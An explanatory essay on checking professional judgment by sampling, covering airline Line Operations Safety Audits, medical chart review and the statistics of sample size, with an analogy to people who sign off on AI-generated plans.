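# Checking professional judgment by sample: airline safety audits, medical chart review and the approval of AI-generated plans

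## Why professions check a fraction of their work

Sampled oversight means examining a fraction of cases in depth to judge the quality of all of them. Accountants do this with invoices. Professional judgment is harder to check this way, because usually only another member of the profession can tell whether a decision was sound, but two professions have decades of experience doing it. Airlines place trained observers in the cockpit on a small share of ordinary flights, in a programme called the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). Hospitals, public insurers and licensing bodies have doctors re-read a small share of other doctors' patient records, which is called chart review. People who read AI-generated plans and decide whether to approve them before anyone carries them out are a newer group, and their judgment now faces a similar check, or perhaps should.

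### Too much work to repeat, too few disasters to count

Airline accidents are too rare to judge pilots by. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or one for roughly every 760,000 flights. Fatal accidents came once in 5.6 million flights over the five years to 2025. Suppose a pilot flies 600 times a year for thirty years. At the 2025 rate, about one such career in 42 would include an accident of any kind, and a pilot twice as accident-prone as the average would still have a 95 percent chance of retiring without one. If an airline waited for accidents to find out which crews had poor judgment, most of those crews would have left before it could tell.

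Outcomes in medicine are more frequent but not much easier to interpret. A patient's death or recovery doesn't reliably show how good the doctor was, and a missed diagnosis may not cause harm until years later. In 2013, the National Health Service in England published results for individual surgeons in ten specialties. In some of those specialties, surgeons operate so seldom that a raised death rate would probably go unnoticed, and readers could mistake a lack of evidence against a surgeon for evidence of skill.

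Checking the work itself requires someone who can do that work. *Peer Review of Health Care Professionals* (2009), a literature review for the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Healthcare, concluded that in many circumstances only a peer can judge a clinician's practice, because a peer regularly does similar work. Such reviews take a lot of peers' time. An observer in a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) commonly spends three to four hours writing up one flight. At three hours each, writing up every flight in 2025 would have taken about 116 million hours, not including time in the air.

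### The cockpit audit

LOSA grew out of managers' doubts at Delta Air Lines about whether pilots used their training on ordinary flights. In 1994 the airline had a new course in crew resource management, which teaches pilots to lead, communicate, share the workload and check one another's actions. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, by the method's developers, Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), recounts that Delta's only evidence of whether pilots did this came from simulator sessions and from line checks, the formal tests that a pilot takes on a scheduled flight and can fail. Many managers thought these were good at finding gaps in proficiency but poor at showing how crews really worked together. Delta turned to a research group at the University of Texas.

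The researchers worried most that pilots would behave differently because they were being watched. The pilots received a letter assuring them that the observations were not tests and that all data would go straight to the university. Within three months, a mixed team of airline and university observers had watched more than 450 scheduled flights from the jump seat, the spare seat in the cockpit. They described each phase of flight and rated the crew on matters such as leadership and cross-checking. TWA, US Airways and American Airlines ran similar audits over the next two years. According to *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), a manual from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, the answer to Delta's question was that crews practised resource management quite differently from the way training departments pictured it.

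Those first audits graded teamwork. In 1996, working with Continental Airlines, the Texas group also began to record threats, crew errors and undesired aircraft states. A threat is a difficulty from outside the crew that the crew must manage, such as bad weather, a controller's mistake or ground staff loading the wrong amount of fuel. A crew error is an action or inaction by the crew that departs from what the crew or the airline intended or expected. Dialling the wrong altitude counts as an error even if the pilot corrects it a moment later. An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed or configuration that adds unnecessary risk, such as an unstable approach to the runway. The researchers assumed that crews meet threats and make errors every day. They cared about how the crew responded, which a rating for leadership could not capture. Continental then trained all its pilots in managing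 error and repeated the audit in 2000 to see whether anything had changed.

(The dates vary with the teller. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, puts the start of development in 1991 and the Continental step in 1997.)

ICAO endorsed the method in 1999. By the time its manual appeared in 2002, the archive held observations from more than 2,000 flights at eight airlines. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), an advisory circular for US airlines, made confidentiality and non-jeopardy fundamental to the process. Non-jeopardy is a guarantee that nobody will use what an observer sees against the person observed. The developers define a LOSA by ten features, several of which exist to make pilots believe that guarantee. The programme is voluntary, and an airline needs no approval from the regulator and need not share the results. A full audit takes six to twelve months from planning to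 report, and the FAA recommends one every three years.

### The second reading of the chart

Chart review is older and has no single inventor. An early hospital standard of the American College of Surgeons, which the law firm Horty Springer (2021) quotes, called on medical staff to analyse their clinical experience at regular intervals, based on the records of patients "free and pay". The college's efforts led to the creation in 1951 of the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. In 1974 the commission required hospitals to evaluate care regularly through medical audits, as Hospital Peer Review reports in *The evolution of the health care quality professional*. Its 1979 standards required a systematic quality programme that included peer review, according to the Credentialing Resource Center's *Peer review quality measurement and process standardization*.

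The US government took up chart review as an insurer. Congress created Medicare, which chiefly insures older people, in 1965, and soon wanted to check the care it was paying for. The Institute of Medicine's *Medicare* (1990) traces the bodies that followed: experimental associations of doctors from 1970, Professional Standards Review Organizations under a 1972 law, and Peer Review Organizations under a 1982 law. The 1972 law's organizations were nearly 200 local groups of doctors, whose first task was to judge whether patients needed to be in hospital. They found that checking every admission for this was excessive and eventually left out about half, but they never agreed on which admissions to check or how large a sample was enough.

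By the late 1980s their successors reviewed a random 3 percent of Medicare admissions. They also reviewed cases chosen for a reason, such as an unusually long stay or a return to hospital within 31 days, which brought the total to almost a quarter of all admissions. Congress had expected review under the 1972 law to control costs, while the reviewing doctors thought they were assuring quality. The Institute of Medicine concluded that quality almost surely suffers when one body must do both. Some of the early organisations had let hospitals review themselves, and there the work often became what the institute called "paper compliance". In February 1991 a Senate subcommittee took up the institute's advice. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Medicare Quality Assurance* (1991), the advice was to put less emphasis on reviewing individual cases to control the use of services.

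Canadian licensing bodies took a simpler course and sampled doctors. In 1980 the College of Physicians and Surgeons of Ontario set up a programme of peer visits to randomly selected practices. McAuley, Paul and colleagues reported in *Five-year results of the peer assessment program* that 82 percent of the 918 doctors assessed from 1981 to 1985 had neither deficient records nor an unsatisfactory level of care. Wenghofer, Williams and Klass explain in *Factors Affecting Physician Performance* that one assessor reads 20 to 30 complete patient records, discusses the findings with the doctor and fills in a 46-item form. The college assessed 2 to 3 percent of doctors a year, a rate at which the average doctor would be assessed once every 33 to 50 years. Of 532 family doctors it assessed between 1997 and 2000, 78 percent had satisfactory practices.

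*Redeveloping a workplace-based assessment program for physicians using Kane's validity framework* (Hodwitz, Tays and Reardon, 2018) reports about 1,700 assessments a year among 30,000 doctors, with 93 percent satisfactory in 2016. The rise from 78 percent does not show that Ontario's doctors improved, because the earlier figure covered only family doctors and the college was rebuilding the programme from 2012 to 2017. The rebuilt programme kept the conversation. According to CPSO's *Peer and Practice Assessment*, it lasts 30 to 60 minutes, and doctors have told the college that it is often the most valuable part.

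Other provinces use different methods. In British Columbia, the assessor and the doctor both pick charts, some at random and some by type of patient, and the assessor also sees prescribing data and comments from colleagues and patients. *Risk Based Regulation in Quality Assurance* (November 2024) analysed 2,401 of these assessments and classed 22 percent as poor, meaning the doctor had to take remedial steps.

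### What the other methods miss

Before LOSA, airlines already had accident reports, incident reports, flight recorders and line checks, and they still use all of them.

Accident investigators work backwards from a known disaster, so they already know that the decisions were bad, which the crew did not. Hindsight can distort chart review too. In one study that the Australian Commission's reviewers cite, doctors judged care more deficient when the patient had come to harm. ICAO compares an accident investigation to an autopsy, which can identify a disease in one body but cannot show how common it is among the living. Investigations also miss the flights on which a crew met the same trouble and dealt with it. They are still the best way to uncover unforeseen technical failures, and ICAO concedes that observers of normal flights would have no frame of reference for "unsafe" if nobody studied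 crashes.

Self-reporting captures the smaller failures that never become accidents, and it gives the crew's own view of why something happened. But people report only what they notice and are willing to admit. ICAO's more basic objection is that crews develop shortcuts around clumsy procedures, and these become so ordinary that nobody thinks to report them. It calls this the normalization of deviance. Omissions can also be deliberate. The Australian Commission's reviewers found that when doctors could choose which events to submit for peer review, they were highly selective, for fear of litigation, embarrassment and breaches of confidentiality.

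Flight-data recording has neither problem. Equipment on the aircraft logs its movements day after day, and analysts look for flights that went outside set limits. They can learn that an approach was too fast and how often that happens at a given airport, but not whether the crew had misheard the controller, accepted a late change of runway or simply continued anyway. And if a pilot catches a mistake before the aircraft goes outside the limits, the data may not show it.

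The line check is closest to LOSA in form, since an experienced pilot sits in the cockpit and watches a scheduled flight. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Line checks* rule, US airlines may use only captains who have passed one within the preceding twelve calendar months. The check must include at least one flight over a typical route. The examiner is a check pilot, whom the regulator approves to evaluate and certify other pilots, according to the FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024). Because a captain's job depends on the result, the captain follows procedures closely, and the shortcuts of everyday flying rarely appear. The airline learns that a pilot can meet the standard, but not how the same pilot flies when running late in bad weather.

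Observing many crews can also reveal a faulty procedure, which an examiner who passes or fails one captain at a time is badly placed to see. The FAA circular gives the example of a callout, a phrase pilots must say at a set point in the descent. If 5 percent of observed crews get it wrong, those crews may have a problem, but if 50 percent do, the fault probably lies in the procedure.

LOSA has gaps too. The FAA warns of "angel" performance, in which crews behave more carefully than usual because an observer is watching. An audit every three years can also miss what happens in between. The FAA therefore treats LOSA and other methods as complements. If an audit finds many unstable approaches, the airline can tighten its rules and use flight data to track compliance until the next audit.

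### A signature on a plan

An approver is someone whose consent an organisation requires before anyone carries out an AI-generated plan. For example, an AI system drafts a plan for emptying and cleaning a town's reservoir over a weekend, and the duty manager of the water supply must sign it before work begins. The plan specifies which valves to close and in what order, which pumps will carry the extra load, and how far the water in the second reservoir may fall. The manager signs on Friday afternoon, and by Monday the reservoir is clean and no household has lost its water.

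She may have followed the plan step by step, compared the lowest water level with Saturday's likely demand, and worked out what to do if a pump failed. Or she may have glanced at the first page, remembered that the last thirty plans had gone well, and signed. That would be rubber-stamping, which means approving something without the understanding that approval is supposed to show. The clean reservoir doesn't show which she did, because a sound plan works whether or not the person who signs it understands it.

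The utility's other sources of evidence have the same problems as the airlines' did. It could wait, perhaps for years, for a plan to go wrong and then judge her in hindsight. It could ask her whether she understood, and she might sincerely say yes and be mistaken. The software may have logged how long the document was open on her screen, but not what she made of it. If the utility announces a test for next month, she will read next month's plan carefully. A comprehension audit, in which she would have to explain a plan to an independent auditor, would at least test her understanding directly. For now, the utility has her signature on thirty-one plans but doesn't know for how many of them she could have explained why the valves close in that order.

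## How cases are drawn and what a sample can show

An auditor who cannot examine every case has to decide how many to examine and how to pick them. For airlines, ICAO would prefer that every crew be observed but accepts that this is rarely possible. It advises observing about 50 randomly chosen crews for a large fleet and about 30 for a smaller one, and warns that wrong conclusions become more likely as the number drops. An airline that observes fewer than 25 should treat the results as "case studies", which show how some crews fly but do not represent the fleet. ICAO counts crews, not flights, so observing the same pilots on a second flight does not add to the sample.

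In its 2006 circular, which it still lists as active, the FAA recommends that each three-yearly audit include at least 50 observations in every fleet, from as many different crews as possible. It also recommends that airlines spread the observations in proportion to departures, so that a fleet with 30 percent of the departures gets about 30 percent of the observations. It advises that each observer take on only 10 to 15 flights, so an audit of 150 domestic flights needs at least ten observers.

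Some airlines use smaller samples. IranAir has carried out two audits of its Boeing, Airbus and Fokker fleets, with at least 10 observations per fleet each time, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit safety organisation. By ICAO's standard, ten flights in one fleet are case studies, although the observations from all the fleets together may still provide some information about the airline.

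Chart reviewers usually sample doctors first, then each doctor's charts. For *Assessment of family physicians' performance using patient charts* (2007), researchers in Quebec randomly selected 25 family doctors from a pool of about 300 and 25 to 40 charts for each doctor, or 625 to 1,000 charts in all. Provincial law requires Quebec's licensing authority to assess doctors whether or not they volunteer, whereas a flight crew may refuse a LOSA observer.

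ICAO calls samples of 50 and 30 crews "statistically valid" but gives no margin of error for either. Whether 50 is enough depends on how rare a failure the airline wants to detect and whether the flights were chosen at random.

### Random draws and triggered draws

In a random draw, every flight or chart in the group has a known chance of selection, and nothing about the case affects whether the auditor sees it. In a triggered draw, reviewers select a case because of something about it, such as a complaint, a death, an unplanned return to hospital, or a patient at high risk. Reviewers can use a random draw to estimate how often something goes wrong across all the work, while a triggered draw is a way to find failures quickly.

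*Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors*, a summary by AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, describes an institution that tried both methods on its surgical pathology cases. Over five years its pathologists re-examined nearly 7,500 randomly selected cases, or 3.5 percent of the total. They found errors in 2.6 percent of them, including 27 major errors, such as a change of diagnosis from benign to malignant. The institution then switched to reviewing consecutive cases in five subspecialties where diagnosis is difficult. Reviewers found errors in 13.2 percent of these 380 cases, 12 of them major. That is about one major error per 32 cases, compared with about one per 280 under random review.

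Anyone who took 13.2 percent for the institution's overall error rate would be wrong by a factor of five. The random review supports an overall estimate, and a sobering one. If 7,500 cases were 3.5 percent of the total, the institution handled about 214,000 cases in those five years, and at the rate the reviewers found, about 770 of them contained a major error. The second look caught 27. Random review at this scale is a way to measure errors, and it corrects very few of them. (Some of the "errors" in the difficult subspecialties may also be ordinary disagreement between pathologists, which AHRQ says is common in parts of the field.)

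In general practice, too, results depend on which patients are sampled. Madden, Lydon and colleagues (2018), in *Potential value of patient record review to assess and improve patient safety*, gathered 15 studies in which reviewers searched patient records for safety incidents. Eleven studies used random samples, three used high-risk patients, and some used more than one kind of sample. In one study, reviewers found 7.3 incidents per 100 records among living patients and 14.8 among dead patients. Both figures may be accurate, but only the first comes close to describing the practice's ordinary patients.

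Computers have made triggered draws much more productive. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* recounts that early research on diagnostic error relied on cases that had already come to light, such as closed malpractice claims, which tended to be the more harmful ones. Researchers now search electronic records for warning signs. One search, described in *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, looked for emergency patients who had abdominal pain and an abnormal temperature and were admitted to hospital soon afterwards. Doctors read 104 of the flagged records and found a missed opportunity for diagnosis in 31. A similar search for patients with dizziness found missed opportunities in 39 of 82 records. Neither figure measures how many diagnoses doctors missed among patients the searches didn't flag. A patient who went home with the wrong diagnosis and then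 changed hospitals, for example, might not set off a trigger.

An organisation can review both routine cases and cases that follow an incident if it keeps the results separate. The hospital in *Code S*, a study of peer review as a way to find system errors, combined them in one database. Its routine reviews took place whenever a doctor's credentials came up for renewal. The researchers suspected that these cases had lowered the overall rate of system errors, but they could not separate the two groups to check.

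Airlines face the same choice. The FAA suggests a broad sample for a first LOSA, but lets an airline aim later audits at routes or airports where pilots' reports or flight data already suggest problems. Such an audit can show what goes wrong at a difficult airport, and how often, but not how the airline flies elsewhere. Because the FAA advises finishing all observations within one to three months, an audit is also mostly evidence about that time of year. The FAA suggests that an airline might choose the bad-weather season because it is more interesting.

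### What fifty flights can rule out

Suppose that a certain failure occurs in a share p of all cases and that an auditor draws n cases at random. The chance that any one case is free of the failure is 1 − p. The chance that all n cases are free of it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of meeting at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure occurs on 1 percent of flights, the formula gives an audit of 50 flights, the recommended size, a chance of 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent, of finding it at least once. The audit would probably miss it. For a 95 percent chance of finding it, the airline needs to sample 299 flights, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05. For a failure on one flight in a thousand, it needs to sample 2,995.

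| Cases drawn at random | Chance of meeting a 10% failure | Chance of meeting a 1% failure | Chance of meeting a 0.1% failure | Highest rate still plausible if no failure appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 26% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% | 5% | 6% |
| 299 | over 99% | 95% | 26% | 1% |
| 2,995 | over 99% | over 99% | 95% | 0.1% |

The last column reverses the calculation. It gives the highest true failure rate at which an auditor would still have at least a 5 percent chance of finding no failures in n cases. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a value of p close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Finding no failures in 50 flights is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would average 60 failures a day and still have about a 5 percent chance of a clean audit.

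When a sample does include failures, it can be used to estimate a range for the true failure rate. If observers see 5 failures in 50 flights, the best single estimate is 10 percent, but a 95 percent confidence interval by the commonly used Wilson method runs from about 4 to 21 percent. With 50 failures in 500 flights, the estimate is still 10 percent, but the interval narrows to about 8 to 13 percent. The smaller sample shows that the problem is neither negligible nor universal, which may be enough for a manager to decide on new training, but it is too small to rank this fleet against another that had 3 failures in 50 flights.

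ICAO's figure of 50 therefore suits common faults. An audit of that size will almost certainly find a shortcut that one crew in ten takes, and common shortcuts are much of what LOSA was designed to find. It will almost always miss a lapse that occurs once in several thousand flights.

All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure and that each case is independent evidence. If reviewers missed half the failures, they would need 598 cases instead of 299. Cases are often not independent. Two flights by the same crew usually resemble each other more than two flights by different crews, which is a good reason for ICAO's rule of counting a crew once. If an auditor observes each crew m times and the results within a crew have a correlation of r, then n flights give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) flights by separate crews. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty flights,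 two by each of 25 crews, give about as much information as 33 flights by separate crews.

The same correction matters more for charts, because a reviewer reads so many from each doctor. Suppose someone uses 750 charts, 30 from each of 25 doctors, to describe all the family doctors in a region, and charts from the same doctor have a correlation of only 0.1. The 750 charts then give about as much information as 190 independent ones. If the reviewers want to know what share of the region's doctors have some bad habit, their sample size is only 25, however many charts they read.

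### Why the number matters more than the fraction

A random sample of 50 flights measures a failure rate almost as precisely at a large airline as at a small one, even though it covers a much smaller fraction of the large airline's flights. Suppose that a failure occurs on 10 percent of flights. An audit of 50 flights out of 1,000 covers 5 percent of them and has a standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth, of 4.1 percentage points. An audit of 50 out of 100,000 covers 0.05 percent and has a standard error of 4.2 points. Because the flights are chosen at random, the ones left out have no special tendency to differ from the ones audited.

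The size of the whole group affects the standard error only through a correction, the square root of (N − n)/(N − 1), where N is the number of cases in the group and n is the number sampled. The correction stays close to 1 until the sample takes in a large part of the group, as it can at a very small airline. If a tenth of crews share some habit, observing 30 crews gives a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points in a fleet with 60 crews and 5.4 in a fleet with 1,000. The first figure is slightly better than observing 50 crews in a huge fleet would give. ICAO's lower number is therefore reasonable for a fleet with a few dozen crews, but harder to defend for one that is merely smaller than the airline's largest.

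Reviewing a fixed percentage of cases gives weaker evidence about small institutions than about large ones. If Medicare's random 3 percent sample of admissions had been applied hospital by hospital, it would have drawn 300 cases from a hospital with 10,000 admissions and 30 from one with 1,000. If reviewers found nothing wrong in either sample, then by the rule of three a failure rate of up to 1 percent would still be plausible at the large hospital, and up to 10 percent at the small one.

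Measuring change between two audits takes more flights per audit than measuring a single rate, because both results are uncertain. The FAA gives the example of an airline whose first audit finds unstable approaches on 16 percent of flights. The airline changes its procedures and training, finds 12 percent in a second audit three years later, and concludes that the changes worked. The FAA gives no total number of flights for this example, but suppose each audit covered 300, a large LOSA by the circular's own standards. The count would have fallen from 48 flights to 36, and the 95 percent interval for the change would run from a fall of about 9.5 points to a rise of about 1.5. The airline could not rule out that nothing had improved. It would need roughly 580 flights in each audit for the interval around a fall from 16 to 12 percent to exclude zero.

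The airline's original target was 8 percent, and about 125 flights in each audit would have been enough to detect a fall that large. A LOSA of ordinary size can therefore detect when a common problem has been halved, but not when it has been reduced by a quarter. Even with a large fall, an airline that ran one audit in winter and the next in summer would have trouble separating the effect of its new training from that of the weather.

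### Giving every fleet a share

A random draw across a whole airline could leave a small fleet with almost no observations. To prevent this, an auditor can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the cases into groups, or strata, such as fleets or hospitals, and drawing at random within each one. ICAO has reason to want this because LOSA evidence suggests that crews' practices vary by fleet. It also considers the type of operation, such as domestic or long-haul, relevant.

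The FAA's two recommendations, to observe fleets in proportion to their departures and to make at least 50 observations per fleet, can conflict. If an airline had three fleets that made 60, 30 and 10 percent of its departures, and it observed 150 flights in proportion, the fleets would get 90, 45 and 15 observations, leaving two below the minimum. To reach 50 in the smallest fleet and keep the proportions, the airline would have to observe 500 flights. If each observer covered 10 to 15 flights, it would need 34 to 50 observers.

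A cheaper solution is to observe 50 flights in each fleet and correct for the fleets' sizes afterwards. Suppose that observers see unstable approaches on 2 of the 50 flights in the largest fleet, 5 in the middle one and 10 in the smallest. Weighting each fleet's rate by its share of departures gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 20, or 7.4 percent. This is a better estimate for the airline than the unweighted 17 out of 150, or 11.3 percent, because the smallest fleet supplied a third of the sample but makes only a tenth of the departures. The rates for individual fleets need no correction, and they're probably what the fleets' managers want to see.

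Drawing the same number of records from each group suits chart reviewers who want to compare places or periods. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care* describes a plan to study weekend and weekday emergency admissions in 20 English hospital trusts, the organisations that run the country's public hospitals. The planned sample is 100 records per trust from each of two periods, or 4,000 in all. Large and small trusts contribute equally, so the comparison between periods is equally precise in each trust, but reviewers would have to weight the records to estimate a national error rate.

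### From a fleet to one pilot

An audit of 50 crews may describe a fleet fairly well but reveal almost nothing about any individual pilot. Most of the fleet's pilots did not take part, and those who did were usually observed on a single flight. If a captain flew an unstable approach that day, it may have been the captain's only one that year. Klinect and colleagues make evaluating the system, rather than individuals, the overarching theme of LOSA, and they report results only for a fleet or an airline. Their reasons concern trust, but a single flight would be too little evidence to judge a pilot anyway.

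Judging individual captains would take far more observations than auditing a fleet. Suppose that 5 percent of a fleet's flights involve an unstable approach, and that the airline wants to identify captains whose rate is twice as high. To catch four out of five of them while wrongly flagging no more than one ordinary captain in twenty, it would have to observe each captain at least 150 times, which is a quarter of a year's flying for someone who makes 600 flights a year. For 500 captains, that comes to 75,000 observations. At three hours of writing per flight, the reports alone would take 225,000 hours, compared with 150 hours for a fleet audit of 50 flights. The developers also try to limit each observer to 15 flights to prevent fatigue, so the airline would need 5,000 observers. It might still wrongly flag about two dozen ordinary captains.

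England's published results for individual surgeons have the same sample-size problem. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* examined bowel cancer operations, for which the median surgeon had 55 cases over three years and the median death rate was 3 percent. With 55 cases, a surgeon whose true death rate was three times the median had only about a 20 percent chance of being identified as an outlier. A 90 percent chance would require more than 200 cases in the same three years.

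Because deaths are rare, Hofer, Hayward and colleagues studied more everyday measures in *The Unreliability of Individual Physician “Report Cards” for Assessing the Costs* (1999). They compared hospital admissions, clinic visits, laboratory use and blood sugar control among 3,642 diabetic patients of 232 doctors, adjusting for differences between patients. Differences between doctors accounted for at most 4 percent of the variation in any of these measures. The rest came from the patients or from chance.

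That 4 percent determines how many patients are needed to judge a doctor fairly. Reliability here means the share of the variation in doctors' average scores that reflects real differences in practice, and a common minimum for decisions about individuals is 0.80. If a fraction r of the variation between single patients comes from the doctor, the average over n patients has a reliability of nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r at 0.04 and 16 patients, the average in the study, the reliability is 0.40. Reaching 0.80 takes about 100 patients. At the health maintenance organisation in the study, a prepaid health plan with its own doctors, more than 90 percent of primary care doctors had fewer than 60 patients with diabetes, so even reviewing every one of those patients would have been too few.

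A doctor who reads whole charts can do better than this, since a chart records both the decisions and what happened to the patient. Ontario and Quebec judge individual doctors from a few dozen charts. If a doctor fails to record allergies in one chart out of five, a reviewer with 25 charts has a better than 99 percent chance of seeing at least one omission. But if the doctor makes a serious misjudgment in one case out of a hundred, the chance of finding one is only 22 percent with 25 charts and 33 percent with 40. Such a review can support a verdict on a doctor's habits, but a clean result is only weak evidence against rare mistakes. The same limit would apply to an approver who signs a few dozen plans a year.

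People who are judged individually by a sample also have a reason to change it. Hofer and colleagues simulated what would happen if the doctors with the worst blood-sugar results dropped the one to three patients whose readings had been highest the year before. The doctors' scores improved greatly even though they treated patients no differently, and even detailed adjustment for patients' health could not remove the advantage.

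### When crews may decline

Crews can refuse a LOSA observer without giving a reason. The observer then asks another crew, so the airline still gets its 50 flights. The right to refuse protects pilots, but it means the sample is random only among crews willing to be watched.

Suppose that one crew in five would refuse to be audited, and that these crews skip a checklist on 25 percent of their flights while the willing crews skip it on 5 percent. The true rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25, or 9 percent. The audit will give an estimate near 5 percent, and a larger audit will only narrow the confidence interval around that figure. The interval accounts for chance in which flights are drawn, but not for the absence of the crews who refused.

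An airline can at least calculate how much refusals might bias its results. If 2 percent of crews refuse and the rest skip the checklist on 5 percent of flights, the true rate must lie between 4.9 percent (if the refusing crews never skip it) and 6.9 percent (if they always do). If 20 percent refuse, the range is 4 to 24 percent, and the airline learns rather little from the audit. Klinect and colleagues report that there are typically few refusals, if any, in which case the bias is small. They would suspend an audit immediately if the number were high. ICAO and the FAA likewise treat an "unreasonably high" number as a sign of distrust, though neither sets a threshold. An airline should therefore count its refusals by fleet and publish the count with the results, because otherwise readers can't tell that a crew declined and another flight was substituted.

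Compulsory chart review avoids this gap, because a doctor cannot opt out of the draw and the notes already exist when the reviewer asks for them. Studies that also need patients' cooperation can still miss some of them. In the diabetes study, 18 percent of the patients the researchers telephoned declined to take part, and another 15 percent never returned the first questionnaire. If those patients were sicker or less satisfied, the doctors who treated them looked better than they should have.

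## How a cockpit observation becomes data

ICAO's manual includes a completed example of the form that an observer fills in for each flight. In this illustrative flight, a Boeing 757 leaves Pittsburgh late for Los Angeles. The captain has flown the 757 for seven years, and the first officer, who is at the controls, has flown it for one month. The example shows what an observer should notice and how cockpit notes become database entries.

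### On the jump seat

The observer has to ask the crew's permission first. The FAA advises observers to carry the letter in which management and the pilots' association endorse the audit, and to walk away after asking so that the pilots can talk it over. If they agree, the observer rides along with no duties. The observer keeps the form out of sight because it would distract the crew, and instead writes a few words per event in a pocket notebook, enough to jog the memory later. The notes include no names, dates or flight numbers.

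Observers should interrupt only if they think the flight is in serious and immediate danger. The FAA suggests that they imagine themselves as guests on another airline's jump seat. They must therefore keep quiet about many mistakes. On the specimen flight, the first officer forgot to set the airspeed bugs, the markers that show the key take-off speeds on the airspeed indicator. An observer who spotted this at the gate would probably say nothing, because the crew still had to run a checklist that should have caught it. At the end of a flight, crews often ask how they did, and the observer must decline to say.

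During the cruise, when the pilots have less to do, the observer interviews them. ICAO's sample questions cover whether line flying differs from training, how closely other crews follow procedures and why they depart from them, what pitfalls the aircraft's automation has, and what the airline should improve. Continental Airlines asks only four or five questions, which its departments choose, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data On Threats and Errors* (2005). One might be how a checklist change has affected the pilots' work. None of ICAO's questions covers the crew's reasons for what it has just done, so the observer usually has to infer them from what the pilots did and said.

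### The write-up

Klinect and colleagues estimate that an observer spends three to four hours writing after each flight. The FAA would let an observer take two flights in a day, but the writing alone would then take six to eight hours.

Observers put most of their effort into writing a narrative for each phase of flight, from the preparations at the gate to the taxi in. They describe what the crew did well and badly and how it handled any difficulties. On the specimen flight, the captain was friendly but hurried, and distracted the first officer, who was new and struggling to keep up, with casual conversation. The captain's briefing did not mention that construction had closed the last 2,000 feet of the runway, and the crew had no plan for stopping if it had to abandon the take-off. For the cruise, the observer wrote only "Routine – no comments". Later, the same two pilots worked together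 very well when they faced a late change of runway and heavy traffic at Los Angeles.

The observer then scores the crew from 1 (poor) to 4 (outstanding) on matters such as briefing, workload and cross-checking. This crew got a 1 for contingency planning before departure and a 4 for its approach briefing. Scoring a crew from "poor" to "outstanding" seems clearly to be evaluation, although the FAA insists that observers record performance rather than evaluate it. The approach worksheet relies less on the observer's opinion. At 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet above the airport, the observer answers yes or no to whether the speed, rate of descent, engine power, flaps and landing gear, and flight path were within set limits.

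### Five kinds of error

The observer also lists every threat and crew error and gives each a code. ICAO's 2002 scheme has five kinds of error.

| Kind of error | What it covers | Example from ICAO's code book |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional noncompliance | A deliberate departure from regulations or the airline's procedures | Running a checklist from memory |
| Procedural | The crew means to follow a procedure but gets it wrong or forgets a step | Dialling in the wrong altitude |
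| Communication | Someone misstates, misunderstands or fails to pass on information | Reading a controller's instruction back wrongly |
| Proficiency | A lack of knowledge or flying skill | Not understanding the automation |
| Operational decision | A choice that no rule covers and that adds unnecessary risk | Flying through a known thunderstorm |

To count a choice as an operational decision error, the observer must also have seen at least one of three things: the crew passed up a reasonable and safer option, did not talk about the decision, or had time to think it over and used the time badly. A weak briefing that breaks no rule and adds no risk isn't an error, though it lowers the crew's score.

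The observer then records how the crew responded to each error. A crew traps an error if it notices the error and deals with it before it has consequences. It exacerbates an error if it notices the error but makes matters worse. It fails to respond if it ignores the error or never notices it. The observer codes the outcome as inconsequential, an additional error or an undesired aircraft state. If the aircraft enters an undesired state, the observer also codes how the crew handled it and whether it ended in recovery, another error or a final outcome such as a long landing or an accident.

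In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation, a first officer enters the wrong waypoint (one of the positions that define the route) in the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft, before departure. The crew finds the mistake when cross-checking the entries and corrects it. This is error 250 in ICAO's code book. If the captain did the checking, the event becomes one row of the worksheet: before departure, procedural, 250, committed by the first officer, detected by the captain, trapped, inconsequential. Small changes in what happened produce quite different rows.

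| What happens | Type of entry | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain finds the wrong waypoint at the cross-check | Procedural error | Trap | Inconsequential |
| The captain finds it but deletes the next waypoint while correcting it | Procedural error | Exacerbate | Additional error |
| Nobody notices until the aircraft has turned off its route, and the crew then steers back | Procedural error | Fail to respond | Undesired aircraft state, from which the crew recovers |
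| The airline's dispatcher put the wrong waypoint in the flight plan, and the crew spots it | Threat | Threat managed | No crew error |

The observer recorded five errors on the Pittsburgh flight. Nobody noticed at first that the airspeed bugs were unset. The observer coded this as a failure to respond that led to an additional error, because the first officer skipped the checklist item that should have revealed the problem. He noticed the unset bugs during the take-off roll. He then called for the flaps to come up too early, and the captain trapped that error by waiting for the right speed. During the climb, the pilots repeatedly failed to cross-check changes of altitude. Finally, the first officer let the aircraft drift and landed it left of the centreline. The observer attributed this to a lack of flying skill and recorded it as an undesired aircraft state.

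That last entry appears to contain a coding mistake. The crew's response is coded as a trap, but ICAO defines a trap as ending without consequence, and the observer's own note calls the error mismanaged. If a teaching example can contain such a mistake, a form that a tired observer fills in after many others probably can too.

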